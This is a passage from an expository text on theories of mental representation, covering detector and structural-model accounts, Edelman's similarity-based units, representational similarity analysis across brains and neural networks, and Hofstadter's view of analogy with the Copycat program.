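One response is that detectors and models both represent. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue for this with a series of spring scales. The first spring tracks weight a little coarsely, stretching in jumps of one centimetre for every gram. The next stretches only once for every two grams, the next for every four, and so on. The last is a switch, which does not move for anything under 100 kilograms and then jumps once. Since no step in the series seems to turn a representation into something else, they conclude that an indicator is a limiting case of a structural representation.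 One might object that the two still differ in degree, as bald people and people with hair do. Morgan accepts that, but he sees no reason why the line between representing and not representing should fall anywhere along the scale.

The series is less persuasive at its far end, where the spring has only two states. With three or more states, the order of the states can match the order of the conditions, which adds something to the pairing of each state with its own condition. This is why scrambling can do damage. With two states, once "on" is paired with heavy and "off" with light, there is no further structure to match. The last spring therefore meets the definition of structural similarity, but the similarity explains nothing beyond what the pairing explains.

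An older argument that detectors represent does not rely on structure. Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that a state can be wrong if it has a biological function. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* describes how Dretske's version developed. At first, a state *V* indicated a condition *T* only if P(*T* | *V*) = 1, meaning that *T* was certain given *V*. This makes error impossible, because a cell that sometimes fires without a fly does not indicate flies. The later version requires, roughly, that *V* make *T* more likely than it would otherwise be. Combined with Dretske's requirement about why *V* is in the system, this allows a cell to have the function of indicating flies even if one in ten of its firings occurs without a fly, and those firings count as mistakes.

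In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond most strongly to small, dark, moving dots, and called them bug detectors. The name makes sense on a function-based theory, since frogs presumably have these cells and their connection to the tongue because snapping at such dots caught bugs. But a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it, and the theories differ on what has gone wrong.

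Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needs from the signal. The tongue and stomach do their jobs only if there is something to eat, so the state means something like "food here", which is false when the frog sees the pellet. Neander looks at what the visual system itself has the function of responding to. For her the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of the pellet, so the frog has not seen anything incorrectly. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot decide between these answers, because the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were usually food.

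The bacteria that follow magnetic north to oxygen-free water raise the same problem more starkly. In the northern hemisphere the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so following it takes them down into the mud. Dretske imagined moving them to the southern hemisphere, where the same habit takes them up towards oxygen that kills them. Their magnetic particles are then in error if they represent the direction of safe water, but accurate if they represent the direction of the field. The biological facts are the same on both descriptions, which is a reason to doubt that function alone determines a single content.

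Ramsey objects that a clear function need not be a representational one. A gardener might plant a tree so that its shadow falls on a bench in the afternoon. The gardener uses the shadow's dependence on the sun, but only for shade, whereas someone who told the time by the shadow would be using it to learn where the sun was. Morgan replies that the example is just as much a problem for structural theories. The length of the shadow matches the height of the sun, so the gardener also uses a structural match without representing anything. If defenders of models answer that the match must guide behaviour towards the sun, Dretske can say the same about detectors.

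The drawback of the function-based view is that it counts a great many things as representations. Millikan accepts that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for exertion, and Kim Sterelny worried that her theory would make saliva represent food. Morgan (2018), in *Mindless accuracy*, concludes that states with accuracy conditions of their own occur in mindless systems such as plants. The view can accept these consequences without contradiction, but then finding a representation inside something is no evidence that it thinks.

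### If neither represents

Facchin accepted much the same comparison as Morgan but drew the opposite conclusion. He agreed that detectors fail Ramsey's demand, and he thought that calling them representations can even mislead researchers. If they said that a battery represents how much longer a machine can run, for example, they might look for how it encodes this message instead of asking how it stores energy. He then argued that some detectors have every feature that defenders of models require. If those detectors do not represent, then the features are not enough to make anything a representation, including an inner map.

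Facchin's argument relies on timing. Suppose someone blocks the infrared beam of a garage door at eight o'clock and again five minutes later. The sensor's states occur in the same order and at the same intervals as the blockages. If they did not, the door might come down on a car, so the system's success depends on the match. Lee and Calder explain that Facchin thinks every detector has such a match, and that some can also work without their targets and register their own errors.

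Lee and Calder offer defenders of models three replies. They could look for a further condition that maps meet and detectors do not, though nobody has yet proposed a good one. They could say that the existing conditions are too coarse, because the match in a rat's map is far richer than that in a garage sensor. Or they could accept that a few elaborate detectors represent. This would not make everything a representation, since a single cell that fires at a stimulus would still not qualify. The last option seems the most natural. A detector that can run without its target and be corrected when it goes wrong is already much like a model, and its origins as a detector do not seem to be a reason to deny that it represents.

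Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue more generally that tracking something is not enough for content, even when evolution has selected the tracking. The rings of a tree vary with its age, but they have no content that could be true or false. A frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to catch food, and its visual system may have failed to do its job, but on their view neither failure is a case of representing something falsely. They think that content begins with shared practices such as language. They call the question of how anything simpler could have content the hard problem of content, and they believe that it has no solution for animals like the frog.

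Defenders of function-based theories can answer that by a state's accuracy conditions they mean only the conditions in which it performs its function. Hutto and Myin will say that this changes the subject. The two sides disagree about whether a biological standard of success can also be a standard of truth. Further study of frogs is unlikely to settle that, since neither side disputes what the frog does or how it came to do it.

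Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object to the idea that a part of an animal could represent. They argue that animals estimate and believe, and that it is nonsense to say their brains do. Lee and Calder reply that a word can apply to a whole and to its parts without changing its meaning, as "rotate" does for planets and their atoms. To find out whether brain processes are enough like a person's use of a map to deserve the same word, we have to examine those processes.

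Other opponents try to explain behaviour without mentioning representations. Some build robots that react directly to their surroundings, and others describe an animal and its environment with a single set of equations. Both approaches have had most success with fairly simple skills of sensing and moving. Morgan doubts that researchers can extend them to thinking about what is absent, as when someone on holiday in Rome, with nothing there to react to, counts the windows of her flat in New York. Lee and Calder expect that some tasks need representations and others do not, so each sort of explanation could be right about different cases.

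### Which disagreements are about words

In a later paper, Facchin withdrew part of his argument. He now thinks that "structural representation" has four senses, and that participants in the dispute about detectors kept switching between them.

| Sense | What matches the target | Example | Does a thermostat's strip qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The parts of one object | A map of Europe | No |
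| Structural simulation | The steps of a computation | A program that tracks a shop's stock | No |
| Structural space | The range of states something can be in | A thermometer | Yes |
| Structural dynamics | The timing of states as they occur | A garage door sensor | Yes |

The stock program subtracts the number of items sold, say 3, from the number in the shop, say 40, and returns 37. This subtraction corresponds to the removal of goods from the shelves. The strip computes nothing, and no single bend in it has parts that correspond to parts of the temperature, so it is neither a simulation nor a map. On Facchin's account, Ramsey was right that simulations are not detectors. Morgan's reply was really about spaces or dynamics, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski then questioned whether some spaces deserve the name. Facchin's own mistake was to treat dynamics as maps. He remains sceptical about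 representation in general, but he no longer says that detectors are maps.

Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, thinks that the four senses conceal a single kind. An analog representation uses one magnitude to represent another, as a thermometer uses height for temperature. If *m* takes each temperature to the height that represents it, then a higher temperature never gets a lower height:

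if *a* < *b*, then *m*(*a*) ≤ *m*(*b*).

A thermometer can show the same height for two temperatures if they differ by less than it can register. Maley extends the account to several dimensions. A meteorologist can draw a heat map from thermometers spread across a region, and it would be odd if the map were a different kind of representation from the thermometers. Time is another dimension, so a match in timing does not need a separate category. Maley also rules out arbitrary pairings, such as one that pairs 0, 1 and 2 degrees with heights of 12, 44 and 5 centimetres. One can invent a relation that this pairing preserves, but the pairing does not preserve the order of the magnitudes.

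This explains well why a scrambled strip is no longer like a map, but it fits some real maps less well. A railway diagram may show only which stations are joined by track, which is not a matter of amount. Maley also doesn't say what makes something a representation. He notes that a statue in his office warms and cools with the room without representing the room's temperature. So his thesis implies that the strip is a structural representation if it represents anything, but leaves open whether it does.

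Patrick Butlin has proposed that something is a model because of what it represents, not because of its format. A list of how warm a room will be after an hour with the furnace on, and after an hour with it off, looks nothing like a map. But unlike the position of a thermostat's strip, it represents what would follow from different actions. If a model must have that kind of content, the strip is not a model, however well its shapes match the temperatures.

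Much of the dispute over whether detectors are structural representations is therefore about words. Specifying whether the term requires a match in the range of states, in their timing or in the parts of a single object settles whether the strip qualifies. Whether to call the strip a representation at all is also partly verbal, because everyone agrees about how it works. The disagreement with Hutto and Myin is not just verbal, because it concerns what truth requires.

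Which relations a system uses, and whether it can use them when its target is absent, are also facts about its mechanism, not questions of wording. These facts matter for the photo program that labels a husky a wolf. If detectors represent, the program does too, and detecting a similarity no longer falls short of representing. But the program would represent only as a thermostat does, and it still would not model anything.

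## The view that a system of similarities is itself a representation

The program that misclassified a husky as a wolf used only the smallest distance it measured and discarded the rest. Some psychologists think the discarded distances are what matter for representation. On their view, a set of states can represent a set of things even if no single state represents anything by itself.

### Squares, rectangles and green flashes

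From Aristotle onwards, many philosophers supposed that the idea of a thing must resemble the thing. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the internal state that represents a square need not be square, but should be more similar to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. In this second-order isomorphism, mentioned earlier, relations among the states match relations among the things they represent, which leaves open what each state is like.

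Let *d* measure how far apart two states are and *D* how unlike two things are, and let *f* assign states to things as before. The match is complete when, for all states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*:

*d*(*x*, *y*) < *d*(*z*, *w*) if and only if *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) < *D*(*f*(*z*), *f*(*w*)).

This is structural similarity again, with "are more alike than" as the relation. It is therefore just as cheap as any other structural match.

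Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge how alike the outlines of fifteen American states were, across all 105 pairs. They analysed the judgements with multidimensional scaling, which plots items as points and places them closer together the more alike they seem. Different people's layouts agreed surprisingly well, and states of similar shape and elongation ended up together. The layout was much the same whether people saw the outlines or only imagined them, so what they were comparing did not depend on having the shapes in view.

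### Edelman's tuned units

In *Representation is representation of similarities* (1998), the computer scientist Shimon Edelman starts from the fact that people misjudge the slant and curvature of surfaces but are good at telling which shapes are alike. This would be odd if the visual system built a replica of each shape (which he calls representation by similarity), but it makes sense if the system preserves only how the shapes compare (representation of similarity).

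In his model, called Chorus, each unit is a detector that learns one reference shape, such as a cow or a car. It responds most strongly to that shape, and less strongly the more a new shape differs from it. The new shape's representation is the list of all the units' responses.

Suppose cartoon animals differ only in leg length and neck length, each measured in centimetres above some minimum. Reference animal *A* has legs 0 and neck 0, *B* has legs 6 and neck 0, and *C* has legs 0 and neck 6. Each unit's response is 10 minus the distance between its reference animal and the animal shown. For a new animal *X* with legs 2 and neck 1, the units for *A*, *B* and *C* give the responses (7.8, 5.9, 4.6). For another, *Y*, with legs 1 and neck 2, they give (7.8, 4.6, 5.9).

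Anyone who knows where the reference animals lie can work out exactly what *X* looks like from its distances to them. The responses imply that *X* is 2.2 from *A*, 4.1 from *B* and 5.4 from *C*. The squares of these distances, before rounding, are 5, 17 and 29. If *l* is the leg length, subtracting the square for *B* from the square for *A* gives 12*l* − 36 = −12, so *l* is 2. Doing the same with *C* in place of *B* gives a neck length of 1.

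A brain presumably has no such table of reference animals, but it can recover how similar the animals are by comparing the lists with one another. By symmetry, the ten pairs of the five animals have only six different distances.

| Pair | Distance between the animals | Distance between the lists |
|---|---|---|
| *X* and *Y* | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *X* and *A* | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| *X* and *B* | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| *X* and *C* | 5.4 | 7.9 |
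| *A* and *B* | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| *B* and *C* | 8.5 | 12.0 |

The numbers in the two columns differ, but their order is the same.

Edelman distinguishes three grades of fidelity. The lowest is distinctness, which requires only that different shapes get different states. Serial numbers would achieve that, but they would not help with a new shape. The next grade preserves nearest neighbours, so that the shape most like a given one also has the closest state. A system can then treat a new animal as it treats the most similar familiar one. The highest grade preserves the full rank order of distances, as the lists in the table do. From enough of this ordering, one can reconstruct the whole arrangement of shapes, apart from its size, orientation and whether it is a mirror image.

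A system that kept only the strongest response would confuse *X* with *Y*, because unit *A* responds to both at 7.8. The weaker responses distinguish them, but the photo program discards those. Edelman argues that any smooth mapping that loses no dimension will roughly preserve the order among shapes that are already fairly alike. He doesn't expect the full order to survive across all possible shapes, because only a mapping that scales everything evenly could guarantee that. The theory therefore covers comparisons among four-legged animals better than comparisons between giraffes and teapots.

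A pilot version with ten units placed a giraffe, which it had not been trained on, among the other four-legged animals. When the ten dimensions were reduced to two for plotting, a manatee appeared near a van. The similarities were more reasonable in the full ten dimensions, where the manatee was closest to the tuna, then the cow, then the car.

### A cross made of animals

In 1996, Florin Cutzu and Edelman tested people's sense of similarity with computer-generated, three-dimensional shapes that resembled animals. They chose the settings for generating the shapes to form a pattern, which in one experiment was a cross. No single shape displayed the cross. Depending on the experiment, viewers compared pairs of shapes, matched a shape to one they had just seen, or recalled shapes from long-term memory. The researchers combined response times and error rates into a table of how similar each pair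 seemed, then applied multidimensional scaling to it.

The layout recovered from the viewers reproduced the cross. It scored 0.99 against the true layout on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, but this is less impressive than it sounds because layouts with the points shuffled averaged 0.86. The difference is clearer in the mismatch that remains after fitting one layout over the other as closely as possible. This was 0.66 for the recovered layout and averaged 3.14 for shuffled ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

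A model with tuned units yielded the cross, with a mismatch of 1.11, but distances between the raw images did not, so viewers were not simply comparing pictures point by point. People did worse when the researchers turned the animals into star-shaped nonsense objects by moving each animal's parts to a common centre. The experiment is good evidence that people preserve similarities among shapes of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence for tuned units, since Edelman accepts that other smooth mappings would also recover the cross.

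### Whether things are alike apart from us

A creature that flees anything whose list of responses is close to the list for wolves exploits the match between lists and animals, because its safety depends on that match. The husky's state can also be wrong, in the sense that it is closer to the states for wolves than it should be. But this assumes that there is a fact about how alike huskies and wolves are.

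The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that there is no fact about how similar two things are until someone says in what respect to compare them. Any two things share endlessly many properties. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin give the example of a plum and a lawn mower. Neither can hear well, and both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, less than 1,001 kilograms, and so on.

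Satosi Watanabe turned this into a theorem. If every way of selecting from three objects counts as a property, including selecting none or all, there are eight properties. Any two objects share exactly two of these, the one that selects only that pair and the one that selects all three. With *n* objects, every pair shares 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> properties, so no pair is more alike than any other unless some properties count for more.

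In *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined*, Hahn and Chater (1998) used Goodman's argument to criticize Edelman. His experiments generated shapes from a few settings, so the distance between settings was a reasonable measure of how alike the shapes were, but the natural world wasn't generated that way. They concluded that Edelman had matched the experimenter's description with the viewer's, rather than a mind with the world. They also pointed out that 101010101010 and 010101010101 look alike although they differ at every position. A measure that compares the strings position by position therefore fails to match the viewer's sense of similarity. A measure based on the fact that both strings alternate does match it, but only because the theorist took that measure from the viewer.

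Edelman replied that shape, at least, has a natural measure of difference, which is the mismatch that remains after one outline has been moved, turned and resized to fit another as closely as possible. By this measure, a plum differs little from a melon and a lot from a lawn mower. He thought the alternating strings were a special case that takes some sophistication to notice. *Renewing the respect for similarity* (2012) repeats that perceptual similarity is "out there" and adds that it is worth tracking because similar causes tend to have similar consequences.

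This answers the charge that similarity is arbitrary, but shapes must still be similar in some respect. Allowing outlines to slide and turn but not to bend is a choice, and Edelman mentions the drooping watches in Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, which we recognise as watches because we do allow bending. Once the choice is made, there is a fact about how alike two shapes are. The right choice for a given animal presumably depends on what the animal needs. Edelman similarly expects natural selection to have favoured whichever aspects of a habitat matter for survival. His theory then relies on biological function, as do theories on which detectors represent, and it has the same difficulty in saying exactly which aspect the function picks out.

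### Lopsided and shifting likeness

Judgements of similarity, unlike distances, often depend on the direction of comparison. Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

Edelman answers this problem by keeping the lists of responses the same and changing how the system compares them. When people judge how similar one thing is to another, they seem to treat the second as a standard. So he multiplies each unit's two responses, weights the product by how well that unit distinguishes the standard from other things, and adds up the results. (A further weight allows for context.) Suppose two units respond to a pony with 2 and 3, and to a horse with 4 and 1. Without weights, the similarity is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 in both directions. If the first unit is twice as useful as the second for picking out horses, the pony's similarity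 to the horse becomes 2 × 8 + 3 = 19. The horse's similarity to the pony stays at 11 if neither unit is especially useful for picking out ponies.

So lopsided judgements do not refute the idea that the underlying states are arranged by distance. But the weights are flexible enough to fit many results, and Edelman admitted that nobody yet knew how well they would reproduce people's judgements.

Other commentators doubted that a single measure of similarity was enough. Peter Földiák noted that a red cherry is like a red bus, and a red bus is like a green bus, but a red cherry is hardly like a green bus. He also objected to representing a giraffe as something between a camel and a leopard, because that description could equally fit a predator with a hump. Robert Goldstone argued that if objects have five parts, each drawn from fifteen types and related to the others in one of eight ways, storing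 whole objects could take about 24 billion representations, while storing parts and relations takes only 23 elements.

Edelman agreed that whole-object similarities should work alongside some representation of structure. The philosophical paper *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* similarly holds that perception represents the spatial arrangement of parts in one way and likenesses in another, through a similarity space. This concession is substantial, because a list of likenesses to a camel and a leopard may place a giraffe correctly among animals without recording that its neck is joined to its body.

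### Something has to use the similarities

An outside observer can measure the distance between two internal states, but it is less clear what inside the system does so. Choe (2002), in *Second Order Isomorphism*, argues that adding another part to measure it would only bring back the inner reader. He proposes that a connection between two related states lets one activate the other, rather than recording that they are related.

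He imagines a creature with six detectors, one each for apples, oranges, the colour red, the colour orange, the word "red" and the word "orange". Experience has linked the detectors for things that usually occur together. When the creature sees an apple, an orange and the word "red", the detectors for both fruits, both colours and the word "red" respond. The link from the colour orange then activates the detector for the word "orange", which the creature has not been shown. This is the only detector activated purely from inside, and it happens to complete the analogy "apple is to orange as 'red' is to what?"

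Choe concedes that an orange alone would have produced the same word, so the creature may only be completing a familiar pattern. Still, he shows how a system could use relations among its states without an inner reader. Edelman's units could also do this if, for example, whatever controls fleeing responded to any list close enough to the list for wolves.

### Burge's test

In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, the philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that animals can sort stimulation in useful ways without perceiving anything. For Burge, perception begins with constancy, the capacity to pick out the same thing or property while the stimulation it causes changes. A white cup in shadow may send less light to the eye than a grey cup in the sun, yet we still see the white cup as white and the grey cup as grey. A system that only sorted light by intensity would classify the white cup as the darker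 one.

The photo program fails this test because it sorts pictures without separating the dog's features from the effects of the light. Two pictures of one husky, taken at noon and at dusk, can be further apart as lists of numbers than pictures of a husky and a wolf on the same snow.

Edelman's units do better. He trained one on ten random views of an object and then varied the view and the shape separately. Its response changed little with the view but fell as the shape changed. He requires only that changes of shape affect the response more than changes of view do. This looks like at least a simple form of shape constancy. Burge might want more, since a response can be steady for uninteresting reasons. A smoke alarm that averaged its readings over a minute would not go off for brief puffs of steam, but it would not perceive smoke any better.

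The units pass part of the test because they learned in training which differences to ignore. Comparing inputs with stored examples would not have been enough. So if Burge is right, detecting similarity can be part of perceiving the world, as long as the similarities are between things and not merely between the stimulations those things cause.

### Whether two minds can share a structure

Edelman pointed out that his mathematics works as well if we replace the world with a second observer and ask whether two people's states match each other. Paul Churchland had based a theory of meaning on a similar idea, treating a concept as a position in a space of possible brain states, so that similar concepts have nearby positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this explains similarity only within one space. Two people have different numbers of neurons, connected differently,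 so their spaces have different dimensions. Churchland had not said when a position in one person's space means the same as a position in another's.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match, because one can compare distances. For each network, they measured the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, then calculated how well the two sets of distances correlated. The result does not change if one space is rotated, reflected, shifted or enlarged, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

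They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gave 196,251 distances between pairs of samples to compare. They gave each network the light readings in one of four codes, which they likened to the senses of different species. Five networks learned each code, starting from different random weights. The distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same code, and above 0.8 across three of the codes.

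Some of that agreement existed before training. The distances in two of the three codes already correlated almost perfectly, and those in the third correlated with them at about 0.6. The fourth code numbered the samples, so its distances had almost nothing in common with the others, and networks trained on it were somewhat less like the rest. Every network also learned the same five labels. Any two networks that group reds together and separate them from blues will be partly alike, whatever else they have learned about colour.

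Fodor and Lepore (1999) raised a more basic objection in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. The dimensions of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces are the activity levels of units, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties such as being red or being large. Showing that two brains have similar patterns of activity does not show that they have similar thoughts, unless one has already argued that the pattern determines the thought. They gave the example of two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one of them has a view about how far it is from Guadalajara. We cannot learn from any correlation how much that difference matters to whether they share the concept.

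They also asked what gives the dimensions their meaning. If it is a causal link, such as one between red things and some internal state, then the concept of a dog could get its meaning from a causal link to dogs, and its position among other concepts would be unnecessary. Laakso and Cottrell rely on such links, because they pair up states in different networks by the input that caused them. One can reply that the link determines which thing a state represents, while the position determines what the system can infer about that thing. But then content depends on detection as well as similarity, which Churchland's theory did not allow.

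Neuroscientists have since adopted much the same method under the name representational similarity analysis. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare people with monkeys. They showed both the same 92 pictures and found similar groupings in a brain region that handles objects, separating animate things from inanimate ones. Researchers now often use the method to compare brains with artificial networks.

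Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Suppose all the cartoon animals in a test have necks exactly as long as their legs, and three of them have legs of length 1, 2 and 4. A system that responds only to leg length puts these three at distances 1, 2 and 3 from one another, and so does a system that responds only to neck length. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly even though the systems respond to different features. Testing both systems on a long-legged animal with a short neck would reveal the difference. Natural pictures contain many coincidences of this kind, such as wolves appearing on snow.

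In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much bolder claim about shared structure, the "Platonic representation hypothesis" that as networks improve, they converge on one model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Using captioned pictures, the researchers checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision network were also its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that showed strong or weak agreement.

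In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues used a strong version of the idea to train a translator between the vector spaces of different text models. They gave it no matched pairs, so it could use only the shape of each space. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is hard to explain unless the spaces have similar shapes. But the models had all learned from text, so the shared shape could come from the way people write.

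Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that the usual measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same items still tended to be neighbours in vision and language networks, but the distances between them differed. In Edelman's terms, the networks share nearest neighbours but not the full rank order. That is enough for two systems to generalise alike from familiar cases to similar new ones, but not to reconstruct one system's whole arrangement from the other's.

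## The view that nearly all thinking is analogy

In *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter argues that analogy, going from familiar cases to similar new ones, is nearly the whole of thinking. He dislikes the phrase "analogical reasoning" because it implies that analogy is a special kind of reasoning, and he considers reasoning itself a fairly marginal part of mental life.

### Concepts as packages of analogies

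Hofstadter counts any inexact match between something new and an existing concept as an analogy. A woman who meets an unfamiliar dog and thinks "dog" has made one, because the dog differs from every other dog she has met. He treats more abstract cases the same way. Suppose he reads a newspaper report about one group violently driving another out of a region, and the phrase "ethnic cleansing" comes to mind, although it isn't in the report. The phrase might have come to him just as easily if he had heard the report or read it in Braille. He calls this high-level perception, and he sees no sharp line between it and recognising a helicopter by its rumble.

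One of Hofstadter's examples is the word "shadow". A tree casts a shadow where it blocks the light. The desert east of the Cascade mountains in Oregon lies in their "rain shadow". After a snowfall, we could call the green patch under a tree a snow shadow. A war leaves a kind of shadow in a population, because people who died young had no children, and births stay low for decades. In each case an obstacle blocks something that flows, so less of it reaches the region beyond. A girl on her school swimming team may be in the shadow of her mother, an Olympic swimmer, though here it is harder to say what flows. Hofstadter finds no point at which ordinary uses of the word end and novel ones begin, and he concludes that "a concept is a package of analogies".

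Hofstadter thinks that we also get from one concept to the next by analogy. He once waited at the far end of a long pier in a Danish fishing village, hoping that a friend would spot him there instead of bumping into him in the streets. Some fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. After many ordinary attempts, he became excited about words beginning with "kn". Just as he realised that this would probably fail too, he remembered the pier. The ordinary attempts corresponded to walking around the village, and the "kn" words to the tip of the pier. He believes that thinking is a loop of such remindings, in which a memory comes to mind, then its parts, and one of those parts brings up another memory.

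Anecdotes like this are weak evidence, because people don't notice when a relevant memory fails to come to mind. Slips of the tongue are somewhat better evidence. People sometimes say "easy-go-lucky", a blend of "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky", and Hofstadter thinks such blends reveal several categories competing to label one situation. They are good evidence of competition, but they do not show that each category came to mind by analogy.

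Hofstadter developed the thesis with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), which argues that categorising and making analogies are the same process. Much of the book describes how concepts grow. A small child first uses "Mommy" for one person, then extends it to other children's mothers, and as an adult easily understands "motherland". Hofstadter and Sander use the same idea to explain mistakes. Children who learn division as sharing expect the answer to be smaller than the number they started with, so they are puzzled that 10 divided by a half is 20. The book also traces discoveries to analogies, including Einstein's 1905 comparison of light to a gas, which led him to propose that light comes in particles. If categorising meant looking things up in a fixed list, the way people extend concepts to new cases would need a separate explanation.

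### Building a description while comparing

Hofstadter thinks this kind of matching is more than detection. The *FARG Research Overview*, by his research group at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, defines making an analogy as linking the crude mental representation someone has built so far of the present situation to a stored representation of one or more earlier situations.

The group also describes a continuum from recognising the colour red to recognising the irony when a surgeon dies of the disease she used to cure. The definition fits recognising the irony better than recognising the colour, because it is hard to say what a crude representation of redness would add to a red detector's response.

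Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) gave the main argument that analogy involves more than noticing a similarity. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) lists the steps that researchers usually consider necessary: recognising a relevant earlier case, mapping it onto the new one, transferring information and learning from the result. Chalmers and his co-authors add building the descriptions of the cases, which they think happens at the same time as mapping and interacts with it.

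Their example is DNA. Someone who compares it with a zipper thinks of two strands that separate and join again. If she compares it with the source code of a computer program, she thinks of a sequence that carries instructions, and the two strands hardly matter. A single description of DNA prepared in advance would suit both comparisons only if it contained nearly everything she knew about DNA, and she would still have to select the relevant part.

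They criticized earlier programs for leaving out this work. BACON, for instance, rediscovered Kepler's law relating the planets' distances from the sun to the lengths of their years. But its programmers had given it a table of just those two quantities, while Kepler had to find out for himself which quantities mattered.

Chalmers and colleagues concluded that no separate "representation module" could supply finished descriptions, even in principle. *Analogy Just Looks Like* (1998), written by supporters of the rival theory, defended dividing analogy into stages. The conclusion against a separate module seems stronger than the DNA example justifies, because such a module could supply a rough description and revise it whenever problems arose in the mapping. But the example does show that the comparison must be able to affect the description. In the photo program it cannot, because measuring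 the distance between two lists of numbers changes neither list.

### Copycat at the end of the alphabet

Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to show how a comparison could change a description. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) introduces the program with a puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, how would you change *ijk* in the same way? Almost everyone answers *ijl*. The puzzle is harder with *xyz*, because *z* has no successor. The table combines people's answers, taken from *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001), with the program's answers.

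| Answer | What "the same way" means |
|---|---|
| *xya* | The last letter moves forward, and the alphabet starts again after *z* |
| *xyd* | The last letter becomes *d* |
| *xyy* | The last letter cannot move forward, so it moves back |
| *xy* | The last letter disappears |
| *xyz* | Every *c* becomes *d*, and there are none |
| *yyz* | The first letter moves forward |
| *wyz* | The first letter moves back |

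Each answer preserves some aspects of the original change but not others, and the phrase "the same way" does not specify which to preserve. Goodman made the same point about similarity when he argued that two things are alike only in some respect. Copycat is a proposal about how a mind might choose which respect matters.

The program contains a network of about sixty concepts, such as "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". When two linked concepts are close together, one can easily "slip" into the other, meaning the program treats them as counterparts. Many small routines take turns, in a partly random order, to link letters, group them and pair them across strings. A number called the temperature starts at 100, falls as these structures come to fit together and rises when they break. A higher temperature makes the program's choices more random.

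Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, describe one run on *xyz*. The routines link the letters of *abc* as successors and pair *c* with *z* because both are rightmost. They form the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and the temperature drops almost to zero. The rule then fails because *z* has no successor, so the temperature jumps back to 100 and the existing structures start to break up.

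The failure also makes the concept of *z* highly active, and this activity spreads to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet". A routine then pairs *a* with *z*, which requires "first" to slip to "last" and "leftmost" to slip to "rightmost". These slips make others easier. The routines regroup *xyz* from right to left, as a series of predecessors, and pair *c* with *x*. "Rightmost" has now slipped to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", so the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives *wyz*.

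Many people find *wyz* the most insightful answer, because *abc* is at the start of the alphabet and *xyz* is at the end. Copycat rarely produced it, and more often gave *xyd*, *xyz* or *yyz*. The answer *yyz* changes the leftmost letter instead of the rightmost, but still replaces it with the next letter in the alphabet rather than the previous one. The most common human answer is apparently *xya*, which Copycat's designers ruled out so that the program would have to deal with *z* having no successor.

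Another puzzle shows that the answer Copycat finds most often is not always the one that fits best. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should happen to *mrrjjj*? The groups *m*, *rr* and *jjj* have lengths of one, two and three, so one possible answer is to lengthen the last group, giving *mrrjjjj*. Mitchell reports that in 1,000 runs, Copycat gave that answer 42 times and the more obvious *mrrkkk* 705 times. But the rarer answer had a lower average final temperature, 21 compared with 43, which means that it rested on more coherent structures.

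Copycat therefore does more than detect a likeness. Its link between *a* and *b* stands for a relation between the letters, and the program uses that link to work out an answer. The comparison also changes how the program describes *xyz*, as the 1992 argument requires. However, the temperature measures how well the structures fit together, not whether they are true. The first description of *xyz*, as a series running from left to right, was accurate but did not help the program find an answer.

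Copycat also depends on its programmers more than the criticism of BACON might suggest. They supplied the concepts of successor and opposite, ranked the concepts by abstractness, and gave the program letters that it did not have to recognise from their shapes. So Copycat shows that a description can emerge from a comparison, but only in a very small domain whose basic concepts the programmers had already chosen.

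### If any inexact match is an analogy

The strength of the thesis depends on what counts as an analogy. If any inexact match between a new situation and an old one counts, the thesis is nearly true by definition, because no two situations are exactly alike. Critics have complained that this broad definition makes the thesis too vague to test.

Even this broad reading supports only the claim that analogy plays some part in nearly all thinking, not that nearly all thinking *is* analogy. A schoolgirl who multiplies 47 by 6 on paper must recognise the marks as digits, and each recognition is an inexact match. She then recalls that 7 times 6 is 42, writes down the 2 and carries the 4. Hofstadter could say that she recognises the situation as one that calls for carrying. She does, but this only helps her choose the rule, and she gets the answer by following it. Hofstadter himself allows that his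 view may be too broad.

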